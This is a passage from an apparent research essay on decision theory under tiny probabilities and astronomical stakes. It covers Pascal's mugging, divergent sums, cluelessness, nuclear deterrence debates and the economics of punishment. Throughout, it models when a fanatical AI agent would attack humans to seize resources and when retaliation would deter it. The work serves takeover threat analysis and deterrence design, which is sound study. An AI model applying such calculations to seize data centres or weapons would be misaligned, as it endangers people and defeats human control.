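The idea that remote possibilities cancel is an old reply to Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that believing in God brings an infinite reward if God exists, so even a tiny chance that he exists makes belief the better bet. Critics answered that other gods are possible too. Diderot remarked that an imam could reason in the same way. There could also be a god who rewards only unbelievers. If each choice would earn an infinite reward from some possible god, the wager gives no reason to prefer belief.

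*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) adapts this reply to finite stakes by continuing Bostrom's dialogue. The mugger has offered Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and Pascal is reaching for his wallet when a stranger interrupts. The stranger says that if Pascal refuses, one of the mugger's companions might give him the same number of happy days for refusing. Pascal thinks this is no less likely than the mugger keeping his word, so he doesn't pay. The mugger's trick was to draw attention to the remote rewards of paying and away from the equally remote rewards of refusing.

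The reply needs a closer match between outcomes here than it did against the original wager. If the rewards are infinite, belief and unbelief both have infinite expected value, even if one god is a thousand times likelier than the other. If the rewards are finite, a thousandfold difference in probability makes a thousandfold difference in expected value. Hiller and Hasan therefore require each unlikely outcome of one choice to have a counterpart under the other, with the same probability and value. The details can differ, so the wallet might grow wings and fly into the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over, and into Pascal's own sink if he keeps it. But the totals must be equal as far as Pascal can tell, and the stranger concedes that Pascal should perhaps pay if they were not.

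The condition fails in some everyday cases. When Pascal drives his car, the emissions have a slight chance of making the world worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so he has a reason to avoid frivolous drives. The mugger might also knock him out. The mugger points out that this danger divides into a huge number of possibilities, one for each quadrillionth of a second at which the blow might land, each too unlikely to matter. But stepping back makes every one of them less likely, and standing still has no matching advantage, so Pascal steps back.

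Attack and restraint are more like this last case than like the mugger's offer. An AI that seizes data centres and weapons raises its chance of controlling the universe by a route it understands. Restraint may also leave it some chance of control, perhaps through a successor, but nothing makes the two chances equal. Retaliation is even less symmetrical, because a deterrer who prepares to punish only an attack is deliberately making the penalty more likely after an attack than after restraint.

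Symmetry is more plausible when the agent knows of no connection between its choice and the outcome. Suppose it wonders whether unknown beings are simulating its world and will punish it for attacking. With no evidence about what such beings want, it has just as much reason to think they will punish it for holding back. The chance of punishment is then the same either way, so it contributes nothing to Δq.

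A far-fetched prize can still favour one choice over the other. For example, if humans would forbid the physics experiments that Salamon's AI wants to run, the hope of strange physics gives the AI a reason to attack.

### How exact the balance must be

The tails also cancel if attacking raises the chances of both the prize and the penalty by exactly offsetting amounts, so that Δp·W = Δq·L. If the prize is ten times the size of the penalty, attacking must add exactly ten times as much to the chance of the penalty as to the chance of the prize. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because the probabilities depend on factors such as defences and the agent's abilities, while the sizes depend on what the agent values, and nothing adjusts one to fit the other.

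The two products don't have to cancel exactly, because C can outweigh a small difference between them. But as the stakes grow, that difference must be a smaller fraction of the products for C to outweigh it. In the table, the prize and penalty are equally large, attacking adds about one in 10 billion to the chance of each, and C is 1,000.

| Size of prize and of penalty | Each product | Largest imbalance that C can outweigh |
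|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 100,000 | 1 part in 100 |
| 10^20 | 10 billion | 1 part in 10 million |
| 10^30 | 10^20 | 1 part in 10^17 |

Suppose that in the last row Δp is larger than Δq by one part in a billion. The prize then outweighs the penalty by 100 billion units, which is 100 million times C, and the agent attacks. If Δq is larger by the same proportion, the penalty outweighs the prize by as much, and the agent doesn't attack. When Yudkowsky introduced the mugging, he pointed out that unless the remote possibilities cancelled exactly, the tiny difference between them would dominate an AI's decision.

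Hiller and Hasan could answer that Pascal gives the two sides equal weight because he has no reason to favour either. That is a good answer for someone who knows nothing about what the mugger's companions will do, but it doesn't help an agent that has been studying its opponent's defences, because even weak evidence will move one of its estimates by more than a billionth. An agent whose tails did balance would also be very unpredictable, since the next piece of news could reverse its choice.

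### Sums that depend on the order of adding

The cases so far have had one prize and one penalty, but an agent with unbounded utility may consider an endless series of outcomes, each larger and less likely than the last. Suppose that for every positive whole number n, attacking brings a gain of 2^n with probability 2^−(n+1), and a loss of 2^n with the same probability. The agent then has a one-in-four chance of gaining 2 and the same chance of losing 2, a one-in-eight chance of gaining 4 and the same chance of losing 4, and so on. The probabilities add up to 1, and restraint is worth 0.

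The gains alone are essentially the St Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle. In the version Hiller and Hasan use, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins 2^n roubles, where n is the number of heads. Each possible prize adds half a rouble to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite. A player who maximises expected winnings should therefore pay any price to play, and in their example Pascal pays a million roubles and wins four.

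One traditional answer is that no casino could pay the largest prizes. This doesn't protect Pascal from the mugger if Pascal thinks there is some chance that the mugger can pay any amount. It also doesn't protect an attacker that gives some probability to prizes of every size.

Each gain adds one half to the expected utility of attacking, and each loss subtracts one half. If the agent pairs each gain with the loss of the same size, every pair adds to zero, and attacking seems to be worth as much as restraint. The agent could instead set aside the first gain and pair the gain of 4 with the loss of 2, the gain of 8 with the loss of 4, and so on. Each pair still adds to zero, but the first gain is left over, so attacking seems to be worth one half. Setting aside the first 4,000 gains gives a value of 2,000, and setting aside the first 4,000 losses gives −2,000. Each arrangement counts every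 gain and loss exactly once, and expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer any one over the others.

The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek drew attention to this kind of problem in 2004 with the Pasadena game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the game pays 2^n/n dollars when n is odd and charges the player the same amount when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the terms 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they come to about 0.69, but in a different order they can come to any number, or to infinity.

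Several proposals extend expected utility theory to games like these. Kenny Easwaran suggested valuing the Pasadena game at about 69 cents, because the average payout will very probably be close to that if someone plays many times. This doesn't work for the attack, because its average outcome never settles near one value. If the agent could repeat the attack about a million times, there would be an 86% chance of at least one gain or loss over a million, which is enough to move the average by a whole unit. The same is true of a trillion repetitions and outcomes over a trillion.

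Easwaran also examined a rule that ignores all outcomes beyond some cut-off, adds up the rest, and then raises the cut-off without limit. Every cut-off keeps or removes a gain and its matching loss together, so the rule values attacking at zero, the same as restraint. A small bonus for attacking should then make it the better choice. But if attacking brings an extra quarter of a unit whatever happens, a cut-off of 1,024 keeps the loss of 1,023.75 and removes the gain of 1,024.25, and the total is about −1/4. A cut-off of 1,500 keeps both, and the total is about +1/4. The total keeps alternating between these two values as the cut-off rises, so the rule no longer gives an answer.

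Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two options in each possible state of the world and taking the expected value of the difference. This method makes attacking with the bonus better than attacking without it by exactly a quarter of a unit, which is clearly right. But the difference between attacking and a restraint worth 0 is the original series, so the method cannot rank those two. It does work if the agent would get the same astronomical gain or loss in each state whichever option it chose, because the tails then cancel and C determines the ranking.

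The order of the sum matters even if the agent is almost certain that no such series exists. A one-in-a-million chance of facing it shrinks each term to half a millionth but still leaves infinitely many terms. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal runs into this problem when he tries to protect himself by trusting larger promises less. The mugger replies that for a promise of x days, 2^x companions will silently make the same promise. Pascal gives that story one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, but an infinite sum divided by 1,000 quadrillion is still infinite.

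In their many-muggers reply, Hiller and Hasan allow Pascal to ignore an endless series of possibilities if he can match it, one for one, with an equal series on the other side. They say this leaves classical decision theory intact. But if both series have infinite totals, the theory cannot subtract one from the other. Matching them is a sensible extra rule, but it doesn't follow from the theory.

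The difference between an undefined total and a total of zero also matters to a deterrer. An ordinary reward for restraint would be enough to prevent an attack worth exactly zero, but if the total is undefined, adding any finite reward leaves it undefined.

The problem disappears if the agent's utility has a ceiling but no floor. The gains then add only a limited amount, while the losses still add up to minus infinity, so the agent refuses to attack. The problem also disappears if the agent is certain that no outcome can exceed some size, because the sum is then finite. For example, if the agent considers gains up to 2^60 and losses up to 2^50, attacking is worth ten halves, or 5 units, whatever order it adds them in.

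### Not knowing which tail is larger

Even if one tail outweighs the other, the agent may be unable to work out which. Hilary Greaves discusses this kind of ignorance in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping an old lady across a road might delay traffic, change which children people conceive, and so change the whole future. But for every story in which helping leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. Greaves thinks it is reasonable to let such possibilities cancel.

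Greaves contrasts this with cases in which there are real arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Giving away malaria nets saves children, but it also affects population size, which might have good or bad further effects. Being unable to tell whether these effects are good or bad overall does not show that they add up to zero.

An agent considering an attack is more likely to be in the second position. It may have reasons to think humans will respond slowly and reasons to think they have hidden safeguards. If its evidence doesn't support an exact probability, a range may describe its uncertainty better. Suppose it puts both Δp and Δq between one in a trillion and one in a billion, and the prize and the penalty are each worth 10^20. Both products then lie between 100 million and 100 billion, so the advantage of attacking could be anything from about −99.9 billion to +99.9 billion.

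Suppose humans offer the agent 1,000 units to refrain. The offer lowers both ends of the range by 1,000, but the agent still cannot tell whether attacking is better. If the tails had cancelled, attacking and refraining would have been tied, and the offer would have made refraining better.

The agent could replace each range with a single best estimate, and it would then no longer be clueless. Many decision theorists think a rational agent must have exact probabilities. But the agent's two estimates would almost certainly differ, and because the stakes are astronomical, the difference would decide its choice. Other theorists think such estimates are too arbitrary to rely on so heavily.

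If the agent keeps its ranges of probabilities, expected utility theory alone doesn't determine what it should do. A permissive rule allows any option that is best on at least one probability within the range, so it allows both attack and restraint. A more cautious rule picks the option whose lowest possible expected utility is highest. If attacking could have an expected utility as low as −99.9 billion and restraint is worth 0 for certain, the agent refrains. But if the agent fears what humans might do to it in peacetime, and the expected utility of restraint could be as low as −500 billion, it attacks under the same rule.

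The economist Truman Bewley proposed that people facing this kind of uncertainty stay with their present plan unless an alternative is better under every probability they consider reasonable. Under this rule, an agent at peace will stay at peace, and one that has begun an attack will continue it.

The agent might also look for more evidence. With so much at stake, even a little information about the two probabilities could be extremely valuable. An agent that waits can usually attack later, but it may be unable to undo an attack. This is a reason for restraint, though a weaker one if the agent expects humans to shut it down soon.

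Finally, the agent could ignore the consequences it cannot assess and decide by C. It would then act as though the tails had cancelled, but only because it had adopted a new principle. An agent committed to giving every outcome, however unlikely, its full weight may have no reason to adopt such a principle.

### Arming and disarming in the 1980s

Western writers on nuclear weapons in the 1980s faced a choice in which either option could lead to disaster. Keeping the weapons risked a nuclear war, while giving them up unilaterally risked Soviet domination or a nuclear attack against which the West could not retaliate.

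Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, argued that a nuclear war might exterminate humanity. He accepted that extinction might not happen, because there might be no war, the two sides might not use all their weapons, or the environment might prove resilient. But he held that extinction differs in kind from every other risk, because nobody would get a second chance. Even if the chance of extinction is small, he reasoned, what humanity stands to lose has no limit, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that people should treat the issue as if they were certain that using the weapons would end the species.

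Schell offered this as a mathematical analogy. Taken literally, it counts against any policy that leaves some chance of extinction, including disarmament, because an infinite loss at one chance in a billion is as bad, in expectation, as an infinite loss at one chance in two. Schell points out that disarmed nations could rebuild their weapons, perhaps within months, and that even if they also destroyed the factories and blueprints, they would still know the physics. Deterrence and disarmament therefore both have an infinite expected loss, and comparing those losses gives no reason to prefer either policy.

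One remedy is to prefer whichever policy makes the infinite loss less likely. George Schlesinger proposed a similar rule for Pascal's Wager: choose the option with the best chance of the infinite reward. The rule would support disarmament only if disarming made extinction less likely, and Schell's analogy does not help settle whether it would.

Douglas Lackey avoided infinite values by counting deaths. *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985) summarises a calculation he had published three years earlier. He estimated that a war between two nuclear powers would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. If saving lives matters most, deterrence is better than disarmament only if an attack under disarmament is more than fifteen times as likely as a war under deterrence. For example, if disarming carried a 15% chance of an attack, deterrence would have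 to keep the chance of war below 1%. Lackey did not believe deterrence was that effective, so he favoured disarmament.

A fanatical agent makes the same comparison of ratios once the stakes are large enough for C not to matter. Both policies could lead to disaster, but Lackey did not infer that the two risks cancelled. His conclusion depends on probabilities that nobody could measure, though he thought some estimates were too optimistic to believe. In a note, he supposes that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, and that American drivers kill 20,000 people a year. At that rate, driving would take 10,000 years to kill as many people as the nuclear winter. He asks whether anyone can honestly believe that deterrence will last longer than that without a catastrophe.

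Gregory Kavka doubted that anyone had reliable figures for such a calculation, but he thought people could still rank the outcomes by how bad and how likely they were. For such choices he proposed the Disaster Avoidance Principle, which recommends the option with the lowest total probability of disaster, whichever disaster that might be. McMahan (1986) quotes and disputes the principle in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*. Kavka thought war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament, so he favoured deterrence even though it made war, the worse disaster, more likely.

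McMahan replied that this ranking isn't enough, because deterrence might also fail to prevent Soviet domination, and a nuclear war might happen even after the United States disarmed. The principle clearly favours deterrence only if war after disarmament is at least as likely as domination under deterrence, and McMahan thought it might well be less likely. The table gives two sets of invented probabilities that put the four possibilities in the same order.

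| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| War after disarmament | 1% | 1% |
| Domination under deterrence | 2% | 3% |
| War under deterrence | 3% | 4% |
| Domination after disarmament | 6% | 5% |
| Total under deterrence | 5% | 7% |
| Total after disarmament | 7% | 6% |

Deterrence has the lower total in the first set and disarmament in the second, so someone who knows only the order cannot apply the principle. According to McMahan, Kavka also conceded that if war under deterrence is likely, trying to avoid every disaster matters much less than trying to avoid the worst one. Kavka thought the probability of such a war was low, while McMahan thought it was significant.

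Kavka's principle would be no use to a fanatical agent, because it counts two disasters equally even if one is a billion times worse than the other. McMahan's own principle takes severity into account. It favours a policy that makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad one more likely, provided the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease. But a fanatical agent that thought war a billion times worse than domination would accept an extra 10% chance of domination to reduce the chance of war by just over one in 10 billion.

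## What decides which tail is larger

From here on, we assume that the agent's prospects have definite totals and the tails do not cancel. At astronomical stakes, the agent then attacks if Δp/Δq exceeds L/W. L/W depends on what the agent values and on how much each side could physically do. Δp/Δq depends on the agent's evidence and on how quickly its probabilities fall as the stakes rise.

### The shape of utility

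In the table, "long-shot attack" means that a large enough prize could make the agent attack no matter how small Δp is. "Long-shot restraint" means that a large enough penalty could make the agent hold back no matter how small Δq is.

| Utility | Example | Long-shot attack | Long-shot restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded above and below | An AI that wants a thousand paperclips and no more | No | No |
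| Bounded above only | A CARA agent whose wealth can fall below zero | No | Yes |
| Bounded below only | An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible | Yes | No |
| Bounded neither above nor below | An AI that gains one unit per blue paperclip and loses one per red paperclip | Yes | Yes |

A bound on utility keeps an unlikely outcome from dominating a decision only if the outcome's probability is low enough. Suppose an agent assigns peace a utility of 0, the best possible outcome 1,000 and the worst −10^12. A one-in-a-billion chance of the worst outcome then lowers its expected utility by 1,000, as much as a guarantee of the best outcome would raise it. At that probability, the agent behaves much like one whose utility has no lower bound.

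Two agents with no bounds on their gains or losses can also differ in whether they attack. Suppose one gains a unit for each blue paperclip, but its loss from red ones is the square of their number. Attacking adds 10^-6 to its chance of the prize and 10^-21 to its chance of the penalty, so Δp/Δq is 10^15. If 10^12 paperclips of each colour are at stake, L/W is 10^12, which is below Δp/Δq, so the agent attacks. It holds back if 10^18 of each are at stake, because L/W is then 10^18 and exceeds Δp/Δq.

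For a CARA agent, α determines how large a loss must be to count as severe. Dhoot and colleagues write the function as −e^(−αx), where x is the change in the agent's resources, which leads to the same choices as Forethought's formula. One of the character traits they use in training is to treat α as a setting that the agent's developers or operator can change. With α at 0.01 per dollar, a $2,000 loss lowers the agent's utility by about 485 million units. Forethought also considers an α of one in a million per dollar, at which the same loss lowers utility by only 0.002 units. At that setting, a loss would have to be $20 million to have the same effect as the $2,000 loss did at the first.

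### Why stakes can outrun probability

A larger promise or threat is usually harder to believe, but *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains why its probability may not fall fast enough to offset the larger stakes. The argument concerns prior probabilities, which an agent assigns before seeing any evidence. A common way to assign them favours simple hypotheses, halving the probability for each extra bit needed to describe the hypothesis in full. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe therefore starts at about one in a million.

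Suppose a stranger claims that he will use powers from outside our world to save 10^100 lives. A full description of those powers, his world's physics and his motives might take more than 332 bits. The claim's prior probability would then be below 10^−100, low enough to offset the number of lives.

The stranger could instead promise to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 raised to the power of 10^100. A prior low enough to offset that would require a description of roughly 10^100 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a very short computer program can specify a googolplex, so the description hardly gets longer and the prior barely changes.

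This problem requires numbers far larger than those in ordinary physics. Yudkowsky thinks stakes of around 10^80, roughly the number of atoms our telescopes can reach, should not cause it. He would put the chance that a random person has the powers to deliver the offer in Bostrom's version below 1 in 10^18. At those odds, the offer is worth less than the one happy day Pascal could buy with the money in his wallet.

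An AI that wants the universe's resources also faces stakes of this ordinary kind. Its chance of getting those resources depends mainly on its abilities and on human defences, and it can collect evidence about both. The choice of prior matters more for possibilities such as strange physics or punishment by beings outside the universe.

### Credence that falls with the stakes

In *Counting On Numbers*, Baumann (2009) replied to Bostrom that Pascal's credence, or degree of belief, in the mugger's honesty should fall as the promise grows. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way at first, when the promise is money. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to return 20,000 livres than a smaller sum because he doubts the man has that much. Baumann thinks Pascal's mistake is later giving a single probability for any promise the mugger might make.

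*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, agrees with Baumann but says he gives little justification. With money, the justification is obvious because people run out of it. But if the mugger really can create happy days by magic, the magic might not run out, and a thousand quadrillion days may be no harder for him to create than ten. As the promised number grows, Pascal's credence could then fall at first and level off at the probability that such magic exists, which would be enough for the mugger to exploit.

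Hiller and Hasan give a better reason to doubt the mugger. Someone with vast powers would have little need for Pascal's wallet, so asking for it is evidence that the mugger doesn't have them. This lowers the probability of the story, but it doesn't ensure that the probability keeps falling as fast as the promised reward grows.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty that does grow in proportion to the number of people at stake. Few people can each control the fate of a vast population, because any one person's fate can depend mainly on only a few others. In Yudkowsky's version, someone picked at random has at most about a 100 in X chance of being able to decide the fate of X people. This leverage penalty, as he calls it, makes a promise to save ten times as many people about ten times less likely to be true.

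*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty is too pessimistic about ordinary problems. Since solving global warming could affect trillions of future people, humanity would have to start out believing it had perhaps a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing anything about it. But evidence can overcome that low starting probability. Yudkowsky calculates that people on Earth today would begin with a chance of about 10^−68 of being responsible for 10^80 centuries of future life. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes take in roughly a million bits a second.

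A googolplex is different because no person could take in enough evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist whose colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. The physicist has to reject the equations, no matter how much telescope data supports them, because they imply that our descendants could number a googolplex.

Under the same penalty, evidence can still change what people do. Suppose the stranger tears open the sky, which is a billion times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying. The probability that he is honest rises a billionfold, so paying him now saves about a billion lives in expectation, however many he promised. The agent would pay while remaining almost certain that the stranger was lying. Yudkowsky was uneasy about this but knew of no better prior.

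Under Hanson's penalty, exaggerating the retaliation does not change the attack inequality, because retaliation that is 10,000 times worse is also 10,000 times less likely, and Δq·L stays the same. The penalty favours neither tail when the prize and the retaliation are equally large, since it lowers both probabilities by the same factor. It is unclear how far the penalty applies to an agent that wants paperclips, because Hanson counts people who might have been in the agent's position, and a paperclip could not have been. Yudkowsky thinks the argument also works for positions in a network of causes, without mentioning people.

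### Falling as 1/x and as 1/x²

An outcome of size 1 has a one-in-a-million chance. Each entry in the table is the size of a larger outcome multiplied by its probability, with credence falling at different speeds.

| Size (x) | Probability falls as 1/√x | Probability falls as 1/x | Probability falls as 1/x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.001 | 10^−6 | 10^−12 |
| 10^12 | 1 | 10^−6 | 10^−18 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 10^−6 | 10^−24 |

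In the first case, the mugger can always succeed by promising more. If probability falls as 1/x, a larger promise makes no difference, and if it falls as 1/x², a larger promise makes the offer worse.

The two tails can also fall at different speeds. Suppose the chance of a prize of size x falls as 1/x, and the chance of an equally large penalty falls as 1/x². If the penalty is a million times more likely than the prize when x is 1,000, the two are equally likely at 10^9, and the prize is a million times more likely at 10^15. An agent that holds back at low stakes would therefore attack at high ones, even if its values stayed the same.

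*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues on grounds of consistency that probability should fall as 1/x. If it falls faster, an agent might refuse a single request for $20 but accept 2,000 requests for a penny each, although the total cost and the total promised reward are the same. This inconsistency arises only if the agent judges each request separately. If the same stranger makes all 2,000 promises, the agent can consider how likely he is to deliver the full reward.

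A stronger consideration favours a steeper fall. If an agent considers every possible size, its probabilities must add up to no more than 1. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* points out that they must therefore fall faster than 1/x. Probabilities that fall as 1/x² meet this requirement, but multiplying each by its size gives 1/x, so the expected value is infinite. If the probabilities fall as 1/x³, the expected value is finite. This is why Yudkowsky would combine Hanson's penalty with the complexity penalty.

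Such penalties can look ad hoc. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal begins with a probability that falls roughly as 1/x. When the mugger introduces his 2^x companions, Pascal switches to one that falls roughly as 1/2^x, which makes the expected value of paying negligible again. The mugger asks why he changed the formula, and Pascal admits that his only reason is to avoid an infinite total. In his original post on the mugging, Yudkowsky had called a penalty on large computations a hack. He asked whether it would also require him to believe that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing.

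Hanson's penalty is less open to this charge because it has a rationale unrelated to muggers. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends such penalties more generally as the most promising way to justify refusing a mugger. It concedes that an agent with such a penalty could still take some long shots, and that strong enough evidence could overcome the penalty. An attacker's evidence about its opponent's defences may be that strong.

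### What each side can physically do

For the AI that counts blue paperclips minus red ones, L/W depends on how much matter each side could use, because the same metal can make either colour. Suppose a victorious AI could use about 10^80 atoms, while retaliating humans could use only the Earth, which has about 10^50. The prize is then 10^30 times the penalty, so the penalty would have to be 10^30 times as likely as the prize to deter the AI. Humans could increase the penalty by launching self-copying machines that turn distant planets into red paperclips, though a victorious AI might hunt the machines down. Deterring a CARA agent would take no such effort, since a few thousand red paperclips could be enough.

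If the prize is already the whole universe, a penalty could be 10,000 times as large only if the agent cared far more about the bad use of each atom than about the good use. An agent that cares about people might care this way if the worst suffering is much worse than the greatest happiness is good, though nobody knows how large that difference could be.

If the defender can only destroy, the penalty is much smaller. A resource-linear agent loses the share s of the universe that it expects from peace if it is destroyed, and gains the other 1 − s if it wins, so L/W is s/(1 − s). The penalty is about a hundredth of the prize for an agent that expects 1%, and equal to the prize for one that expects half.

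Retaliation also depends on whether the defender can still act after losing. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, and let r be the chance that a defender able to retaliate on an astronomical scale does so. Assume the agent has no chance of the prize and no risk of the penalty if it holds back. If the defender can retaliate only if it survives the attack, Δq is (1 − p)r. If it has also prepared weapons that work after its defeat, Δq is r.

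These preparations hardly matter against an attacker with a one-in-a-million chance of success, because the defender will almost certainly survive anyway, but they make retaliation a thousand times more likely against an attacker with a 99.9% chance.

An attacker is also easier to deter when the attack is unlikely to succeed. If p is one in a million and r is one in a thousand, Δp/Δq is about one in a thousand, so a penalty slightly more than a thousandth as large as the prize is enough. If p is 90%, r is unchanged, and only a surviving defender can retaliate, Δp/Δq is 9,000. The penalty would then have to be more than 9,000 times as large as the prize, or more than 900 times if the defender could also retaliate after losing.

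### When the model is wrong

The agent's estimates of these probabilities could themselves be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be a catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

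The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and not every serious error leads to a retraction. They distinguish flaws in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the calculations. Even simple calculations often go wrong when lives depend on them. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1–2% of doses are wrong.

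Very low estimates are therefore the least reliable. An agent might calculate a 10^−12 chance of retaliation using a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If the chance of retaliation is one in a million when the model is wrong, the overall chance is about 10^−9. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. If the argument for such a figure also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the overall probability could be that low only if the chance of disaster were below 10^−37 when the argument was wrong.

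Ord and colleagues accept that an estimate could be wrong in either direction. But an estimate close to zero can be too low by far more than it can be too high, so allowing for error almost always raises it. An undetected flaw in an argument is less likely to matter if a second, independent argument supports the same conclusion.

This reasoning needs adjusting for Δp and Δq because they are differences between probabilities. Suppose the agent estimates that attacking adds 10^−12 to its chance of the penalty, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its model is wrong. If the model is wrong, the chance of the penalty is one in a million after an attack and 0.9 in a million after restraint, a difference of one in 10 million. Multiplying that difference by the one-in-a-thousand chance of error raises Δq to about 10^−10. If the unknown danger were greater under restraint, Δq could become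 negative.

Suppose instead that the agent estimates Δp at 10^−6 and Δq at 10^−9, and that each estimate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being badly wrong, in which case the true difference is 10^−4. Correcting for this adds about 10^−7 to both. Δp rises by a tenth, while Δq becomes about 100 times larger, so Δp/Δq falls from 1,000 to about 11. If the penalty is 100 times the prize, the agent attacks before the correction but holds back after it. If the prize had been the less likely outcome, the same correction would have favoured attack.

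Fallibility can raise probabilities only so far. Yudkowsky imagines the mugger asking whether an error-prone brain can be as certain as his target claims to be. The target replies that fallibility cannot raise the probability of every story, because the total would exceed 1. For example, if an agent gave a one-in-a-million chance to each of a billion incompatible stories, the probabilities would add up to 1,000. Model error is therefore a reason to doubt a very low estimate for human retaliation, but it does not give every imaginable punisher a substantial probability.

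### One case with uncertain estimates

In the earlier example, attacking adds one in a million to the agent's chance of a prize of 10^15 and one in a billion to its chance of the penalty. Everyday risks can be around one in a million. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, roughly estimates that crossing a road in the UK without looking both ways carries an 8 in a million chance of serious injury.

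The agent attacks if the penalty is as large as the prize, and holds back if the penalty is 10,000 times as large. Δp·W equals Δq·L when L is 1,000 times W.

The next table shows what the agent should do if its estimates are wrong. An error in Δp and the opposite error in Δq have the same effect on the ratio.

| Error in one estimate | Correct Δp/Δq | L = W | L = 500·W | L = 5,000·W | L = 10^4·W |
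|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Attack | Attack | Restraint | Restraint |
| Δp 10 times too low, or Δq 10 times too high | 10,000 | Attack | Attack | Attack | Tie |
| Δp 1,000 times too low, or Δq 1,000 times too high | 1,000,000 | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Δp 10 times too high, or Δq 10 times too low | 100 | Attack | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint |
| Δp 1,000 times too high, or Δq 1,000 times too low | 1 | Tie | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint |

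In a tie, C breaks the tie and the agent holds back, so when L is 10,000 times W, an error of slightly more than tenfold is enough to change restraint into attack. Two smaller errors can together have the same effect. If Δp is really three times the estimate and Δq a quarter of it, the ratio of Δp to Δq is 12,000 and the agent should attack. When L equals W, changing attack into restraint takes a thousandfold error.

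An agent that knows its estimates are unreliable can average over the possible errors. Suppose it is sure of Δp but thinks Δq is equally likely to be one in a million, one in a billion or one in a trillion. The average is about one in 3 million, because the highest figure accounts for almost all of it. Δp/Δq is then about 3 instead of 1,000, and a penalty ten times the prize is enough to deter the agent. If it is also uncertain about Δp in the same proportions, its average for Δp rises by the same factor and the ratio returns to 1,000.

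The agent may well be less certain about retaliation than about victory, because it can test defences and study earlier attempts to get past them, but has no record of astronomical retaliation to learn from. If its range for Δq is therefore wider than its range for Δp, averaging makes it more cautious.

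## Very severe, very unlikely punishment in law and economics

A deterrer usually has some control over how likely and how severe retaliation is. Economists have studied that choice for decades in cases such as burglary, tax evasion and idleness at work. In their theory, a very unlikely punishment can still deter if it is severe enough. People often don't behave as the theory predicts, but some of the reasons for this do not apply to a fanatical agent.

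### Trading probability for severity

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats crime as a choice like any other. A person offends if doing so has higher expected utility than spending the time another way. If the offender is risk-neutral about money, only the product of the probability and the size of the fine matters. A 10% chance of a $10,000 fine is then just enough to cancel a $1,000 gain from an offence, and so is a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 billion fine.

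Becker measures society's total loss from crime, including the harm from offences, spending on police and courts, and the burden of punishment. If the authorities halve the chance of conviction and double the fine, a risk-neutral offender is no more tempted than before. The harm and the average punishment stay the same, but spending on police and courts falls. The authorities can repeat this step, so Becker concluded that, with such offenders, society would lose least by bringing the chance of conviction arbitrarily close to zero and raising the punishment to match. In a 1973 article on tax evasion, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm described the extreme case as hanging offenders with probability zero.

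Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, state that this extreme case assumes that offenders maximise expected utility and are not risk-seeking, and that punishments can be infinitely severe. Risk aversion strengthens the argument, because a risk-averse offender would rather face a 10% chance of losing $10,000 than a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion. The rarer punishment therefore deters better, and it also costs less to enforce.

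The case for very severe, very unlikely punishment is weaker if offenders like taking risks. Suppose a fine has to be four times as large to feel twice as bad. If the chance of conviction falls from 10% to 0.1%, the fine then has to be 10,000 times as large to deter equally well, instead of 100 times. Becker found that society generally does better with a moderate chance of a moderate punishment if offenders like risk. As with nuclear retaliation, a limit on severity can also mean that no available punishment is harsh enough to deter people when it is very unlikely.

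Becker also noted that juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very harsh, and that society may dislike treating identical offenders so differently. He measured this inequality by dividing the standard deviation of the punishment by its average, which gives √((1 − p)/p) for a chance of conviction p. The result is 3 at a 10% chance and about 1,000 at one in a million. Later economists added that innocent people may be convicted, and that officials may let offenders off in return for a share of the avoided fine.

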